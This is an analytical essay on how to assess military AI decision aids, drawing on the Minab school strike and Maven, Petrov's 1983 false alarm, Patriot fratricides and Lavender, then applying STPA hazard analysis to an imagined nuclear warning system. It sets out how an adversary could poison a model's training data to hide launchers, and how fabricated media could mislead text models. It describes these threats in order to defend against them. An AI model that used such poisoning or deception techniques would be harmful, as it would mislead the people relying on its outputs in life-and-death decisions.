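The outdated label is the best-supported part of this account because it is consistent with the date of the wall, CNN's reporting and the UN mission's criticism that the US failed to update its intelligence. Claims about what staff expected of Maven are weaker because they describe states of mind and come from unnamed people. An official may also prefer to blame misplaced trust in software rather than a superior's decision.

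### What is still in dispute

The UN mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the school strike was an indiscriminate attack, and therefore a US war crime. This standard is lower than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Reuters, via Ynetnews, 2026) reports that the mission judged that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence. Trump said that "mistakes are made". The two accounts differ on what the people involved knew, and the unpublished review may contain evidence on this.

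Reuters also reported that, according to the mission, the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts by Lotz and the Associated Press do not mention a commander. If such intelligence existed, planners had a reason to strike besides the old label, and Maven's recommendation would matter less.

It is less clear whether Maven was decisive. None of the accounts suggests that it mislabelled the school, and a planner working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. A similar mistake occurred in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and the strike went ahead despite an intelligence officer's doubts about the target. Palantir, which develops Maven, similarly says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding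 flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the school strike.

The argument against Maven is that people may have skipped checks because they had it. A planner who spends hours on a list has more chances to open an image and see a playground, but might still not look, so nobody can say that slower work would have saved the school. Maven's logs could help answer this question if they record whether users saw the date of the IRGC label and how long they kept the entry open. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That has little bearing on whether people skipped checks, because Bloomberg's account already assumes that a person decided. On the public evidence, the strike probably would not have happened without the outdated record, but it might still have happened without Maven.

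The official inquiry has moved slowly. A general from outside CENTCOM began it in March and submitted findings in April. Officials then wanted to look further into the causes, which included mistakes going back years. By early July, CENTCOM had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the inquiry. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025, when an intelligence assessment undercut Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. CENTCOM also let only a few officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, although other commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it.

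Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A plan to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections became public on 15 October (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). By 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date.

### What Central Command changed

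CENTCOM responded partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM also added more open-source intelligence to show civilian activity around targets, and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

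These changes address the reported failure, since they give Maven a function that some users wrongly thought it had. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to act on each flag and get the entry changed, which did not happen with the 2019 analyst's note.

The new flags could also create new mistakes. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites, of which 100 have become schools, clinics or homes since the last update. If the software flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, analysts receive 575 flags, and about six in seven are false alarms. Analysts may start to dismiss the flags. The 20 civilian sites without a flag may be in more danger than before if staff assume the software has checked them. These figures are invented, and The Yeshiva World mentions no test that would supply real ones.

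### Three earlier cases

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is the closest of the three cases to a decision to resort to force. On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not be sure. He explained to the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds. The system followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning.

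During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot. Patriot could fire automatically, and in that mode it would fall outside the definition of an AI-DSS, but the crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves in about a minute. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the air war. The inquiry also thought the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.

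A US Defense Science Board task force said in 2005 that Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that many training exercises had already exposed the weakness. It also pointed out that with about 41,000 coalition sorties and some 60 Patriot units, even a very rare error was likely to happen.

The third case is Israel's Lavender software. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target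 was a man. They also said that early in the war commanders permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it was a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military was describing the system's official function and rules, while the officers described what they did on shift, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Outsiders cannot check either account without the army's records.

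### Which failures an assessment could have found

The table lists one failure of each kind for each case. The Minab entries depend on Bloomberg's and CNN's sources, and the Lavender entries depend on Abraham's sources.

| Case | An assessment before use could have found it | Only monitoring in use could have found it | Neither would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Staff expected Maven to detect old records | The civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one | Commanders went ahead despite warnings |
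| Soviet false alarm | One type of sensor could trigger a warning of the highest reliability | Sunlight, clouds and a satellite lined up in a rare way | The outcome depended on which officer was on duty |
| Patriot | The rules for recognising missiles were too broad | A battery went into action without its communications equipment | The Tornado's identification equipment probably failed in flight |
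| Lavender | About one name in ten was wrong | Some targets passed their phones to relatives, so the software tracked the wrong person | Commanders chose to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant |

A test for the Minab failure would have required few resources. An assessor could have taken 50 sites that had become schools or clinics since their last database entry, run them through Maven with its usual staff, and counted how many anyone caught. Asking the staff what they thought the software checked would have taken an afternoon. Such a test is easy to design after the fact, whereas an assessor in 2025 would have faced a long list of possible hazards. The age of the data belongs near the top of any such list, but a hazard like sunlight on clouds might not have been on it.

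In two of the cases, people knew of the fault before it killed anyone. US forces had seen Patriot's identification problem in exercises, and by Abraham's account the Israeli army measured Lavender's error rate and then approved its wide use. The US analyst's 2019 note is a similar, smaller example. An assessment that only recorded the fault would have added little in any of these cases. Someone would have needed the authority to delay or restrict the system until the fault was fixed, and the willingness to do so.

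A different weakness of monitoring is that its lessons often come from accidents. Patriot units had ten days to change their procedures between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the Hornet. With a nuclear warning system there may be no second chance, so the people who monitor it have to learn from false alarms that nobody acted on. They also have to record the alarms that an officer like Petrov dismisses, since a correct human judgement can otherwise hide how badly the machine performed.

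## Who carries out the assessment

No single specialist could have found everything that went wrong before the Minab strike. A database engineer might have traced the outdated record, but learning what staff thought Maven checked would have required someone who studies how people use software, and judging whether one reviewer had enough time would have required someone from a targeting cell. The assessment Assaad and Williams propose is too broad for engineers alone, though they do not list the fields their experts should come from.

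### What the team has to know

The table lists the fields a team needs. Strategy matters mainly for systems that inform decisions to resort to force.

| Field | What it contributes | What a team without it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Traces how separate parts combine to cause harm | Old and new data merged into one misleading picture |
| Machine learning | Examines the training data and the model's limits | A model that has seen only peacetime |
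| Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment | Observes how users read and check outputs | Staff who rely on a check the software does not make |
| Intelligence and targeting practice | Knows how records enter the databases and how reports leave | A correction in a system that planners never open |
| Law | Identifies the judgements a person must make and who is liable | A display that leaves the user nothing to judge |
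| Regional knowledge | Recognises what is normal in a place | An annual exercise that looks like mobilisation |
| Strategy | Considers how each side will interpret the other's moves | A defensive move that looks like preparation for attack |

Safety engineers look for harm that can arise even when every part works as designed. In the warning system that Assaad and Williams imagine, sensor data and intelligence reports arrive with different delays. The threat analysis could combine an hour-old satellite image with a week-old report and describe a situation that never existed. A machine-learning specialist who tested each model separately would miss this error.

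Regional specialists check whether the data fit the place. In Erskine's collection of briefs for the United Nations, Sarah Logan of the ANU points out that English dominates the online text that developers use to build language models. A model might therefore summarise a foreign government's speeches fluently and still miss a threat that a native speaker would notice.

Two other contributors, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, want leaders in a crisis to stay open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that their own actions helped cause that fear. A strategist on the team would ask whether the software's categories allow for this. If the software can label troop movements only as "routine" or "preparing to attack", it has no label for a frightened neighbour preparing to defend itself.

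Besides checking whether the system is lawful, lawyers have to consider how the assessment could affect the state's legal position if the system makes an error. Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia argues that a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it has another recognised excuse. A careful assessment could help a government show that its mistake was reasonable, but would be evidence against the government if it had ignored a warning in the assessment.

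These specialists need to discuss their findings with each other, because they can interpret the same number differently. A machine-learning engineer may be pleased with a model that is right 95 percent of the time, while a targeting officer would work out that, at 340 recommendations a day, it is wrong 17 times a day.

### Davis's experts-in-the-loop

The sociologist Jenny Davis describes organisations as having "experts-in-the-loop" when people with deep knowledge of the subject, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, take the central decisions when AI is involved. In a brief for Erskine's collection, Davis compares this with full automation, in which AI makes and executes the decision, and with "technicians-in-the-loop", in which the people involved have mainly technical skills. AI increases the volume of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects. Davis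 argues that people need knowledge of the subject to interpret that information, deliberate and think through what might follow. For decisions to resort to force, the brief rejects both full automation and technicians-in-the-loop, and recommends prohibiting automation.

Few people would defend fully automating a decision to go to war. Having technicians carry out the assessment is easier to defend because they understand the software best, but they may lack knowledge of the military situation. If the warning software reported a 91 percent probability of attack, for example, a technician might notice that a satellite feed had failed for an hour, but probably wouldn't know that the neighbouring country holds an exercise every autumn and has not called up its reservists.

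Some evidence supports Davis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on civilian decision aids, notes that people with training and experience in deciding without the tool are better able to override a wrong recommendation. The West Point cadets fit this pattern, since they were better than the public at recognising aircraft and at resisting wrong advice. But such experience may become rare, because an analyst who starts work now may never draw up a target list without software.

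Minab is evidence that knowledge of the subject is not enough. By Bloomberg's account, some CENTCOM staff misunderstood what Maven did, even though they were targeting professionals. Davis's brief recommends basic technical training for senior experts. Such training might have helped if it had covered Maven itself, because the staff would not have learned from a general lesson on machine learning whether Maven checked the age of a record.

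### From deciders to reviewers

Assaad and Williams cite Davis's 2024 article, *Elevating humanism in high-stakes automation*, when describing the experts who should conduct the safety review, but the citation fits only loosely. In the brief based on that article, the experts are "core decision makers" who judge whether to use force, and Davis does not discuss safety reviews. Reviewers instead judge whether a system is safe enough for other people to use.

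Much of the argument still applies to a review team. A team of technicians, like technicians in a war room, could find errors without knowing which ones matter. Subject experts on the team would need the basic technical training Davis recommends, since a regional specialist who doesn't know what training data are can't tell the engineers what is missing from them. Davis's call for continued training and assessment of experts applies equally to reviewers.

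Reviewers need more technical knowledge than deciders. A minister has to know that a probability can be wrong, while the review team has to find out how wrong it tends to be and in which conditions. Deciders belong in the chain of command because they answer for the decision, but reviewers should be outside it because they have to assess how the deciders use the system. A general who will rely on the warning software can tell the team a great deal about it, but is badly placed to judge whether generals trust it too much.

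Experts who make the decisions can't replace reviewers, either. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes correcting software by overriding it in real time as "structurally fragile", because operators have the same limits on their information as the system and can process far less of it. A planner who saw only the IRGC label had no more information about the school than Maven did, while a reviewer with a month and access to both databases could have compared them.

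### Where knowledge gets lost

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) divide the people around a military AI system into developers, integrators and users. Developers build the system, and integrators, such as project managers, human-factors experts and lawyers, fit it into an existing organisation. Users include political leaders, commanders and their advisers. Developers often know little about politics or military affairs, and many users have little technical training, so integrators have to translate between the two groups, and they go unnoticed as long as they do this well.

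Their example of what can happen without integrators is the Signal chat in which senior US officials discussed an impending attack in Yemen in 2025. A journalist ended up in the group because an automatic contact suggestion had saved a wrong number on one official's phone. The encryption worked, and the app's developers weren't responsible for officials' address books. The officials apparently never checked how the phone updated those address books. An assessor who examined only the app would have missed the danger.

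*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, rates each group in ten areas, from handling data to planning for emergencies. Developers get the lowest rating, a general lack of awareness, in five areas, including whether they should provide AI for this purpose at all and whether anyone could prove its outputs wrong. Users get that rating in three other areas: understanding the outputs, using them properly and knowing what problem the system is meant to solve. Integrators get it only in emergency planning. The ratings are based on experience of working with mathematicians and AI experts, not on tests, so they are least reliable for ministers and generals.

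Emergency planning deserves special attention from assessors because it is possible that nobody has a plan for an AI malfunction. Müller and colleagues ask developers how they would respond to a malfunction, and developers do badly on this question. Users do better, but they are asked how they would handle a disagreement between the AI and their own team.

Integrators understand both sides and have the best ratings, but they would be reviewing their own work if they carried out the assessment. The team would do better to interview them early, preferably without their superiors in the room.

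### Training and proof of competence

Müller and colleagues write that many university curricula lack suitable training for integrators and that nobody has yet settled what such training should contain. They recommend compulsory induction training and minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities. Assessors would need similar training and standards, and existing safety qualifications offer a starting point.

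IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires organisations to document that the people responsible for safety are competent, which includes knowing the technology, its field of use, safety engineering and the law. The requirements are stricter where failure would be more serious or the design is newer. Certification bodies such as TÜV Rheinland offer qualifications in safety engineering to engineers who have several years' experience and pass an examination. Such a certificate would suit the team's safety engineer, but it would not prove that the holder could examine a language model.

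AI assessors' skills could be kept current in the same way as those of nuclear reactor operators. Reactor operators in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires them to pass a written examination and an operating test. They then repeat the operating test every year and take another written examination at least every two years. AI assessors would have at least as much reason to be retested, because AI changes faster than reactor technology.

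Their training could start with a shared course in which engineers learn how a target gets approval, and lawyers and regional specialists learn how training data shape a model. Candidates would then work on several assessments under supervision. In a practical examination, examiners could plant ten faults, such as outdated records, mislabelled images and a display that hides uncertainty, in a copy of a decision aid and count how many the team finds in two weeks. They should also include a system without serious faults, because commanders will stop listening to assessors who condemn everything. Examining whole teams as well as individuals makes sense, since a fault like the one at Minab can fall between two people's specialities.

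### Scarcity, deference and access

People with both security clearances and the right skills are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a defence ministry can. But no one person needs every skill. If a ministry had 40 decision aids and assessed each one twice a year, with six people from six different fields working for four weeks each time, it would need 1,920 weeks of work a year. That is about 43 full-time staff, or roughly seven in each field. These figures are invented, but they suggest a need for dozens of specialists rather than thousands.

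The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, points to federally funded research centres that already have Pentagon contracts and the secure facilities and technical staff that evaluation requires. Deeks suggests that close allies cooperate on testing, which would also spread the work. Experts on particular regions are harder to find. A ministry may have only two or three cleared experts on a given neighbour, and the intelligence staff will need them during a crisis, when reassessing the system is most important.

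Another objection is that insiders may defer to their commanders. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators may keep quiet about problems when users are much more powerful, and that those users can overrule them or dismiss outside consultants. They also mention that the US Congress bought Abrams tanks the Army did not want, which shows that politicians can overrule even a whole service. Assessors who worked for the programme they were assessing would face the same pressure, and an unfavourable report could delay their colleagues' project.

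IEC 61508 requires an assessor to be an independent person, belong to an independent department or come from an independent organisation, depending on how serious a failure could be. On that principle, another department might assess software that sorts routine drone footage, but a separate organisation should assess software that warns a nuclear-armed government of an attack. Someone outside the programme should also appoint the assessors, set their budget and decide on their promotion. Each assessor should have the right to add a written dissent to the report, even if most of the team favours approval. A law could protect assessors further, but none of these measures would force a commander to follow their advice.

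Outsiders are freer to criticise but may not get the access they need. Insiders can lack access too. Logan notes that intelligence agencies cannot easily examine the data they acquire from vendors. Deeks recommends contracts that give the defence department good visibility into a system's data sets, training and limitations. A ministry should insist on these terms before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier, and should give its outside assessors the same access.

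Documentation may be hard to obtain for a general-purpose language model. Leading developers publish long reports on how they tested their models, but those reports usually reveal little about the training data. Müller and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that such models come with practically no documentation from their developers. Assessors can still test how the model behaves, often with invented intelligence files that contain no secrets.

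Assessors also need to see how people use the system during real operations, and no contract with a software company can give them that access. A mixed team could help, with outsiders designing the tests and cleared insiders from another command running them on classified data. But if the insiders also chose which cases to report, they could leave out the embarrassing ones. At least one outsider should therefore have the clearance to pick cases at random from the system's logs.

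## Defining the system and finding its hazards

Before the team looks for faults, it has to write down what it is assessing, what the system is for and which outcomes it wants to avoid. The team probably won't examine faults outside these descriptions.

### Intended use

For the warning software, a workable statement of intended use might be: "Each hour, the system gives the head of government's intelligence staff an estimate of whether the neighbouring state is preparing a missile attack, to help the head of government decide whether to raise the alert level." This specifies the users, the decision, the adversary and the frequency of the estimates. A vaguer statement, such as "supports national security decisions", would let a minister cite the same estimate in favour of a first strike, although nobody had assessed the system for that use. The statement should also list the uses it excludes.

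Benjamin Zala wants governments to limit what they do with AI-assisted warnings. In a brief in Erskine's collection, he suggests giving priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack or detecting anomalies when verifying arms control agreements. A false alarm in those tasks might divert a submarine or send inspectors to a site unnecessarily, but a false alarm could start a war if a government used the same software to decide whether to strike first.

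The team also has to specify the software, and the word "AI" is too broad for that. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that people should drop the term from these debates as far as possible and name particular systems, because an objection to one type often doesn't apply to another. They describe MetaConstellation, an intelligence product which Palantir says contains image-recognition models that track vehicles, language software that searches text for signs of hostile intent, alerts that follow rules written by the user, and an interface that answers questions in plain English. An image model can mistake a lorry for a launcher, while a rule can fail because someone set its threshold too high. A team that asked only whether "the AI" was accurate could get a good figure for the image model without ever checking the rule.

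Naming the type of software is not enough either. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that context usually matters more than design in judging whether a use is permissible, though they set aside most questions about the context of use.

### The system boundary

The system boundary separates what the team will analyse from the surroundings it takes as given. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends including the parts that designers have some control over. In its example of a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material falls inside the boundary because engineers can prevent it, while the wind, which they cannot control, falls outside.

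On this principle, the warning system includes much more than its software. A defence ministry can retrain the models, redesign the display, hire more analysts and rewrite the procedure for waking the head of government, so all of these belong inside the system boundary, but the neighbour's army does not. In the Minab case, a boundary around Maven alone would have left out the outdated database and the reduced civilian-harm team.

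Zala argues for a wide boundary by first separating two groups of risks, as he also did in a talk at the Australian National University, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023). One group comes from automating the use of weapons, and the other from using AI to inform people, particularly through early-warning assessments. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch addresses automation but doesn't prevent a false warning from persuading that person to launch. Zala therefore wants risk assessments to cover warning intelligence. He would also include conventional precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, which make nuclear deterrence more fragile. For example, a state that wrongly believed someone was disabling its warning satellites might think a nuclear attack was imminent.

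*Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists uses of AI that need assessment even though they are far from any launch decision, including intelligence, simulation, logistics and maintenance. It warns that senior decision-makers may not recognise some of these uses.

A boundary this wide can become unmanageable. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that these exchange data with many others. A team could narrow the boundary by including a component only if a wrong output could change what the head of government hears before an independent source exposes the error. An ally's radar might meet this test but be beyond the ministry's control. The team could then leave the radar outside the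 boundary, treat its data as an input that may be wrong, and ask the ally to report any software changes.

### The imagined warning system

Assaad and Williams describe their imagined system in enough detail for a team to practise on. Its three sets of models use different data:

- **Sensor models** look for missile launches, weapons fire and unusual traffic on strategic routes.
- **Text models** pick out unusual items in intelligence, media reports, policy briefs and transcripts of communications.
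- **Planning models** add data on geography, military resources and the adversary's movements before proposing ways to use force.

The leader doesn't have to use the system and also has human advisers. A team should check whether those advisers work independently of it, because in an emergency they may be relying on the same output.

Some parts of a system may also serve other purposes. For example, a satellite feed that supplies a warning system could also supply a targeting system, and an engineer might change its format for the targeting staff without telling anyone who runs the warning system. Assaad and Williams call such shared parts "entangled", a term they take from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton.

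### Three kinds of complexity

**Interactive and nonlinear complexity** comes from parts that affect one another. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Six parts form 15 pairs, and 12 parts form 66. "Nonlinear" means an effect may be out of proportion to its cause or may appear far from it.

Peacetime labels can cause this kind of problem. People labelled the data on the adversary's movements in peacetime, so the planning models have learned where units go when nobody expects a war. In a crisis, the models might place a brigade in its usual barracks and propose a strike on empty buildings. Their forecast of success would also be wrong, which could make war look easier than it is. Assaad and Williams cite Lavender as evidence that armed forces already rely on data labelled for civilian purposes, but their source is a short commentary, and outsiders know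 little about Lavender's data.

It may also be impossible to trace the cause of a bad recommendation. After a false alarm, investigators might suspect a label from three years ago, a faulty sensor, a recent update or some combination. If they choose wrongly, they will leave the real cause in place. Assaad and Williams insist that people remain liable even so, because software does not act of its own accord.

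**Software complexity** comes from models that learn and produce statistical estimates, which makes their outputs hard to predict or explain. A leader who sees "attack probable" may be unable to tell an error from a rare but real event. Assaad and Williams compare this to the case of Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer credited with preventing the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, when US ships were dropping depth charges around his submarine. Much depended on whether the explosions were an attack or a signal to surface.

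Assaad and Williams add that this unpredictability has limits, because a machine's outputs stay within its purpose and capabilities. This is true of a model that can only choose among four labels, but it is less reassuring for a general-purpose language model, whose capabilities nobody has fully listed. Even a narrow system can do great damage within its limits, since "attack probable" is the kind of output its designers intended. Assaad and Williams also claim that the more intelligent a system is, the less anyone knows about how it reaches its outputs. Current language models complicate this claim because they can write out reasons for an answer. Those reasons may not match the process that produced the answer, so a fluent explanation can hide how little is known about that process.

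**Dynamic complexity** comes from speed and scale. Developers change AI faster than safety rules and laws can follow. Systems spread across many places gather data at different rates, so the threat analysis can combine inputs of different ages, perhaps with no record of the delays. Scale also separates the people who prepare data from the places the data describe. Large technology companies send much of their labelling to workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines, who may know little about the region in question, and armed forces may later reuse the labelled data with poor documentation.

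The three categories overlap, since poor labels cause trouble under at least two of them. A team can use them as a reminder of what kinds of fault to expect, but they do not include a procedure for finding the faults in a particular system.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding hazards that treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines issue commands to keep a system within limits, and accidents happen when those commands are wrong, missing, badly timed or badly carried out. The analysis has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and explain how each could happen.

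**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. It can be a death, a failed mission or a leaked secret. For the imagined warning system, a team might list three:

- **L1:** People die in a war that the state starts without need.
- **L2:** People die in an attack that the state could have prevented or prepared for.
- **L3:** An adversary learns secrets about the state's intelligence.

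Leaving a loss out of the analysis can change the result. In *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) describe how the US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess its missile defences. Their published example uses a fictional interceptor, with accidental launch as the hazard. They conclude that failing to send the "fire enable" command, which allows a launch station to fire, does not contribute to this hazard because no interceptor would launch, though the omission might matter for the mission. If the example had also listed deaths from an incoming missile as a loss, a missing command would have been as serious as a mistaken one.

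For hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise assuming the worst surrounding conditions, keeping the list to about seven to ten at most, describing the whole system instead of one part, and avoiding the word "unsafe", which explains nothing. Under these rules "a sensor fails" is a possible cause, not a hazard. Three hazards will do here:

- **H1:** The state moves towards using force when the neighbour is not preparing an attack (L1).
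- **H2:** The state stays unprepared while the neighbour prepares an attack (L2).
- **H3:** An adversary can read or alter the state's assessment of the threat (L1, L2, L3).

The team then turns each hazard into a requirement by reversing it. H3 becomes "an adversary must not be able to read or alter the state's assessment of the threat".

The **control structure** is a diagram in which commands run down and information runs up. In the warning system, the head of government orders commanders to raise the alert level, strike or stand down, and the commanders direct the forces. Analysts choose which warnings to forward. On a separate branch, the ministry sets requirements for the developers, who release and withdraw versions of the models. Sensor readings, threat analyses and fault reports travel up.

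In this diagram, an AI-DSS supplies information but gives no orders. That information shapes the head of government's picture of the neighbour, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. Analysts can therefore trace an error from the software to a person's beliefs, and from there to an order. Automation bias is one way such an error can spread.

Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose faults, such as information that reaches people who can't act on it. A diagram of the Minab case would have shown that the US analyst's 2019 note about the school did not reach the planners.

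**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table shows them for the head of government's order to raise the alert level.

| Way the order can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The order never comes while the neighbour is preparing an attack | H2 |
| Given | The order comes during the neighbour's annual exercise | H1 |
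| Given too early, too late or out of sequence | The order comes before diplomats have told the neighbour that it is a precaution | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The high alert continues for weeks after the exercise ends | H1 |

Each example of an unsafe order has to state the actual circumstances, because an order is unsafe only in certain circumstances. The leader's beliefs about them belong in the next step. Raising the alert during an exercise will usually do no harm, but STPA requires the team to consider the worst case, so it can't drop the entry just because a sensible adviser would probably object.

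**Loss scenarios.** The team now works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The head of government may have followed a poor procedure, misread correct information, or had information that was false, late or missing. The team also has to consider sound orders that are lost or distorted in transmission, such as an order to stand down that never reaches a submarine. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors like "sensor delay", because a list doesn't show how factors combine.

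A diagram with 12 commands gives the team 48 basic questions, many with several answers, so the work is large but finite. Pereira and colleagues regard this limit as an advantage over methods that leave analysts to decide from experience when they have finished. They also treat each potentially inadequate command as a hypothesis that the team must confirm or reject by examining the real system.

### A short hazard log

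The hazard log records what the team found and what it should check first. In all five entries, the unsafe action is an order that the head of government gives or fails to give.

| Entry | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Hazard | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Peacetime labels | Orders a strike during the neighbour's annual exercise | The sensor models learned from quiet months, so the exercise looks like preparation for war | H1 | Run the models on data from past exercises |
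| 2. Double counting | Raises the alert after a harmless troop movement | The sensor models detect the movement, the text models detect news reports about it, and the threat analysis counts both | H1 | Trace the original sources behind earlier warnings |
| 3. Inputs of different ages | Orders a strike after the neighbour's launchers have returned to their depot | The threat analysis combines a new intercept with a day-old image and displays only the newer time | H1 | Compare the time of each input with the time on the screen |
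| 4. The state's own alert | Raises the alert again after the neighbour disperses its missiles in reply to the first alert | The models have no data on the state's own moves, so a defensive reaction looks like a new threat | H1 | Look for data on the state's own forces among the inputs |
| 5. Poisoned data | Does not raise the alert while the neighbour prepares an attack | The neighbour planted training examples that make certain preparations look routine | H2, H3 | Trace where each set of training data came from |

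The sequence in entry 4 could repeat. The second alert may lead the neighbour to disperse more missiles, which raises the threat estimate again. Better sensors would not help, because the missiles really are moving and the missing information is the reason they moved.

Four of the five entries concern needless force. A team that produced such a log should look harder for missed attacks. Otherwise, it may recommend changes that prevent false alarms but also suppress real ones.

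### Hazards when nothing has failed

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, analysts list a system's components, ask how each could fail and trace the effects on the rest of the system. The method suits components such as a satellite's power supply or a data link, whose failures engineers understand well.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a US spacecraft, shows what an analysis of individual components can miss. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the accident through the control loop. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors reported a touchdown. The software registered that the lander had landed and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, points out that both the legs and the software met their requirements. The designers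 had not accounted for how the two would interact.

Double counting in the warning system works in a similar way. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the neighbour is preparing an attack, and that each set of models is 20 times as likely to raise an alarm when an attack is being prepared as when one is not. One alarm increases the probability to about 17 percent, and two independent alarms increase it to about 80 percent. But if the news reports describe the same lorries that appear in the satellite images, the second alarm adds no information and the probability should stay at about 17 percent. The head of government still sees 80 percent, even though the sensor models correctly detected unusual lorries, the text models correctly picked out unusual news, and the threat analysis combined them with a formula that is correct for independent sources.

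A careful analyst using FMEA could list "threat estimate too high" as a failure and then discover the shared source, but FMEA gives less help in finding it because it directs attention to one part at a time. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish between harmless failures, dangerous failures, and dangerous situations that involve no failure. According to the slides, STPA covers both dangerous groups.

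Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did, and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and for these comparisons they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The accidents they describe are good evidence that analysts need to study interactions, but weaker evidence that STPA is always the better method. A ministry could sensibly use FMEA for its satellites and data links and STPA for the system as a whole.

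### Deliberate attack

STPA handles sabotage by having analysts ask whether an adversary could cause each scenario, for example by forging, blocking, altering or reading information.

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. Ashley Deeks, in Erskine's collection, names it as one way AI could lead a state to use force by mistake. Suppose developers gather training images from public websites, and the neighbour uploads thousands of pictures of missile carriers under a particular camouflage net, captioned as farm vehicles. The neighbour can then hide its launchers under that net on the day of an attack. The model may still have good overall accuracy in ordinary tests, because few test images include the net, so the log includes an instruction to trace where the data came from.

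An adversary may be able to mislead a model without access to its data. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts mistook the final build-up for another exercise. A model trained on data from those months would probably have made the same mistake, even if nobody had tampered with the data and every image and label was accurate.

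False inputs can also reach a model that learned from sound data. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence research centre, describes how AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated alongside it, and both spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. Text models that search the media for unusual items would probably select such a recording because nuclear alerts are so rare, and the forged images might seem to confirm it. A team should therefore check whether the threat analysis labels unverified material, and whether the summary for the head of government keeps that label.

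### What the analysis cannot find

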